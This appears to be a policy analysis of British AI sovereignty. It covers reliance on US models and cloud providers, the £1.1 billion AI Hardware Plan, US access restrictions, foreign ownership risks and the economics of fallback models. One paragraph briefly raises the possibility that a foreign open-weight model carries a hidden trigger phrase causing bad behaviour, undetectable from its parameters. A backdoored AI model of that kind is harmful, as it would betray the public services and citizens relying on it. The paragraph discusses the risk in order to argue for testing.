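Ten of the Cabinet Office's eleven AI tools rely on models from US companies, according to a freedom of information answer that Computer Weekly covered on 5 November 2026. The figure is awkward for ministers because the Cabinet Office leads the government's AI strategy. But it covers only one department, and it doesn't reflect how widely each tool is used or how hard each model would be to replace.

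Britain also depends on American companies for data centres. Computer Weekly reported that Amazon and Microsoft have almost 80% of the British cloud market. Oxford researchers estimated that the UK hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1% (Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, 2026). Foreign cloud companies run most of the rest through a control plane, the software that manages the servers. If a company or its government restricted access to that software, the servers could become useless to British customers.

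More public supercomputers will help, but other countries are adding computing capacity too. The government has promised to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030. If all of Britain's sovereign capacity, now 0.1% of the world's, grew that much while the world's capacity doubled every year for four years, Britain's share would rise only to 0.125%.

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned about this dependence twice in the summer of 2026. In June, its *Rewiring the state* (2026) listed reliance on a few large suppliers and on overseas technology as two of the four main barriers to digital government. The MPs were most worried about Palantir, an American data company. They urged ministers to use a 2027 break clause in Palantir's contract for the NHS's data platform, then build a replacement or look for a British one, according to the committee's *MPs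 warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026).

The second warning, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Science diplomacy* (2026), came out on 7 July, soon after the US government restricted Anthropic's newest models. The MPs concluded that even friendly governments might cut Britain off from important technology. They noted that Washington had also limited OpenAI's latest models to a small group of approved American organisations, as Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* reported. The US later lifted some of the restrictions on Anthropic, but British customers had no say in when their loss of access began or ended.

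### The argument about leverage

Ministers and the committee agree that Britain cannot make everything itself, but disagree about what would keep it safe. The government has relied on leverage, which means making some things other countries need so that they have a reason not to cut Britain off. In the UK government's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that "countries that build chips will build leverage".

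Chi Onwurah, who chairs the committee, replied that leverage may not be enough. Her committee wants the government to decide where Britain must own a technology, where it can develop one with partners and where it can just buy access, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. The previous Conservative government had already set out such a framework, "own-collaborate-access", as reported in Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026).

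A British product gives the country leverage only if other countries would struggle to replace it. Doubleword's gains on Isambard-AI provide almost none, because the company published the settings and anybody can copy them. A British chip that the world's data centres relied on would provide much more, but no British AI chip is in wide use yet.

The government's advisers were still asking for an AI sovereignty plan after the first competitions had opened. Daws (2026) reports in *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan* that the Council warned in October that Britain risked becoming a "high-value AI customer" without urgent action.

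### The £1.1 billion hardware plan

The government is spending much more on chips and supercomputers than on the procurement scheme. It announced the money in June 2026 in the UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), which some coverage calls the AI sovereignty plan. The four largest items add up to £1.1 billion:

- £750 million for a new supercomputer for the AI Research Resource, including £400 million for specialised chips
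- up to £150 million from the state-owned British Business Bank for a fund that invests in hardware companies
- £120 million for developing and testing AI hardware
- £80 million for skills

The total includes both private and public money, and not all of it is new. Only £45 million of the skills funding was new in June, according to the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*. The plan does not list the procurement scheme, which opened almost three months later.

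The first large purchase under the plan is the £146.8 million order with Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, three British companies developing hardware for inference. Sovereign AI invested in OLIX in August and in Fractile in November, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026). The state is therefore both an investor in and a customer of these two companies, which raises the same conflict of interest as in the procurement scheme.

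The government had planned to place the order in the summer, but announced it in December. EconoTimes reported that the first phase of the supercomputer, including this hardware, is due to start in early 2028. Doubleword's 18-month project will be nearly over by then, so it will probably run mostly on American chips.

Another £250 million is still to come for specialised chips. Some of it could go abroad, because the plan does not require the government to buy from British firms, according to Raconteur's *UK AI growth funding*. Allowing foreign bids should get the government a better supercomputer for the money, but it makes the purchase less useful for building up a British industry.

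### How the sums compare

| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| First two contracts in the procurement scheme | £5.1 million |
| Chip order from Fractile, OLIX and Lumai | £146.8 million |
| Procurement scheme, maximum | £180 million |
| Fractile's funding round in November 2026 | Over £500 million |
| AI Hardware Plan | Over £1.1 billion |
| UK public sector's digital technology, per year | Over £26 billion |
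| Microsoft's planned AI data centres, 2025 financial year | About £58 billion |

Microsoft announced its $80 billion figure in January 2025. At that rate, it would spend as much as the whole hardware plan in about a week, and as much as the procurement scheme's maximum budget in just over a day. Britain cannot match the leading AI companies by spending a little more on either programme.

That comparison matters most for frontier models and large data centres, and much less for software that lets a department change supplier, because a small team can write it. The scheme has enough money for several projects like Arondite's.

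The public sector spends £26 billion a year on digital technology, and the scheme's maximum budget is about 0.7% of that. If departments made it easier to change supplier in contracts worth even a tenth of this spending, the change would affect £2.6 billion a year.

Tim Flagg, who heads the trade body UKAI, made a similar case about ordinary public purchasing in City AM's *UK AI plans fall short without backing home firms, warns UKAI*. He argued that Britain does not need to build everything, but should not shut its own AI firms out of public procurement. UKAI's members would benefit from such a policy.

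### What could another country still cut off?

Running a model on British computers protects a service from some kinds of interruption but not others.

| How a department gets its AI | If foreign suppliers cut Britain off |
|---|---|
| A closed American model on its developer's computers | The service can stop at once |
| An open-weight model in a foreign company's UK data centre | The service can stop if the company blocks access to the servers |
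| An open-weight model on a British public supercomputer | The service keeps running, but new chips, spare parts and software updates may not arrive |
| An open-weight model on British-designed chips | The service keeps running, but Britain may be unable to get more chips made |

Doubleword's project is designed to move some work from the first row to the third. This is an improvement because nobody can withdraw a model that the government has already downloaded, so officials would have time to find another supplier.

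The government cannot make the developer of an open-weight model release the next version. Doubleword's test on Isambard-AI ran a Chinese model on chips from Nvidia, an American company, and a Chinese company could stop publishing its models just as an American one could block its service. The best open-weight models also trail the best closed ones by some months. That delay hardly matters for summarising letters, but it matters more for finding security flaws, because an attacker may be using the newer model.

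A foreign model also reflects its developer's choices. The developer might have trained it to avoid certain political subjects or, in the worst case, to behave badly when a prompt contains a particular phrase. Moving the model to Bristol does not remove such behaviour. Nobody can spot it by reading the parameters, so the government would still have to test the model.

Magimay described the result as operational sovereignty without strategic sovereignty. A department can keep its service running and choose where it runs, but foreign companies still determine how good the best available models are.

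British chips would reduce the dependence further but not end it. Fractile can design a processor in Bristol, but the factories that make the most advanced chips are overseas, mainly in Taiwan. The government acknowledged in the hardware plan that small firms have trouble getting access to these factories, and said it would not try to copy every part of the global supply chain.

### Could a foreign company buy the winners?

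The scheme's published terms do not appear to stop a winner from selling itself to a foreign company. The winner keeps its intellectual property, so a buyer would get the technology as well as the staff. The government's licence would normally survive the sale, but it might be of little use if the new owner stopped updating the product. An American owner might also have to follow US export rules, so a US order could interrupt access to the product, as one did with Anthropic's models.

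General law gives some protection. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, a buyer must notify the government before taking more than 25% of a company in certain sensitive fields, which include AI, computing hardware and defence. Ministers can block the deal or attach conditions, but only to protect national security, not to keep jobs or profits in Britain. They would have a much stronger case with Arondite, whose software the armed forces use, than with a firm that makes hospital rotas.

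British technology companies have often ended up with foreign owners. Google bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, and the Japanese company SoftBank bought the chip designer Arm in 2016. Both kept large operations in Britain, and the government presents Arm as a success story in its hardware plan. Foreign ownership does not necessarily remove jobs or skills, but it lets owners abroad make the final decisions about the company.

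Foreign investors can also gain influence without buying the whole company. Fractile's November round valued it at over £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). The investors included CapitalG, owned by Google's parent company, and the American firms Lightspeed and Redpoint. Selling £500 million of new shares at that value would give the investors roughly 10% of the company between them. None would gain control from this round alone, but Fractile could need several more rounds.

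The government could ask for stronger terms in later contracts, such as requiring a new owner to support the product for several years, or having a third party hold the source code and release it if support ended. A complete ban on selling the company to foreign buyers would be harder to justify, because it would make the company less valuable to investors and might drive the best firms away from the scheme.

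### Is partial control worth paying for?

Supporters of the scheme's approach argue that a country can be safer without owning everything, as long as it can change supplier before an interruption does serious harm. This is especially important in defence. Luke Pollard, a defence minister, said that the concentration of AI development in a few foreign countries made it harder to secure "the assurance and freedom of action we need", the UK Defence Journal reported.

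The opposing argument is that weaker tools would make public servants less productive every day, while a cut-off from foreign AI may never happen. Tristan Shortland of the IT company Infinity Group told SC Media UK that "sovereignty doesn't automatically create capability". At an assumed price of £20 a month, £180 million would give 250,000 public servants a leading AI assistant for three years. If an hour of their time is worth £30, each would have to save only eight hours a year to cover the cost. Those savings could begin almost immediately, whereas a research contract may produce nothing useful.

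Whether a department should keep a tested fallback model ready depends on how much damage an interruption would do. Suppose the fallback costs £2 million a year and lets the department switch models in five days instead of 60.

| | Checking benefit claims | Drafting minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of losing the service, per day | £500,000 | £20,000 |
| Loss avoided by switching 55 days sooner | £27.5 million | £1.1 million |
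| Yearly chance of a cut-off at which the fallback breaks even | About 7% | Never breaks even |

The fallback is worth buying for checking claims if the department expects a cut-off at least once every 14 years or so, which is a reasonable fear after the events of June 2026. The department would do better to buy the best tool for drafting minutes and accept the risk of a cut-off.

The second result changes if departments share the fallback. If 20 of them split the £2 million, each pays £100,000, and the fallback is worth its cost at a yearly chance of about 9%, even for the tool that drafts minutes. This is a good argument for a central service like Doubleword's, as long as it has enough computing capacity for all 20 departments to switch to it on the same day. Each department would also have to practise the switch, because an untested fallback may take almost as long to set up as a new service.

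None of this would give Britain a frontier model of its own. The Oxford researchers doubt that any medium-sized country could build one alone. They want Britain to share the work with countries such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, an arrangement they compare to Airbus, the European aircraft maker. In the meantime, they recommend that Britain secure control of the computers its most critical services need.
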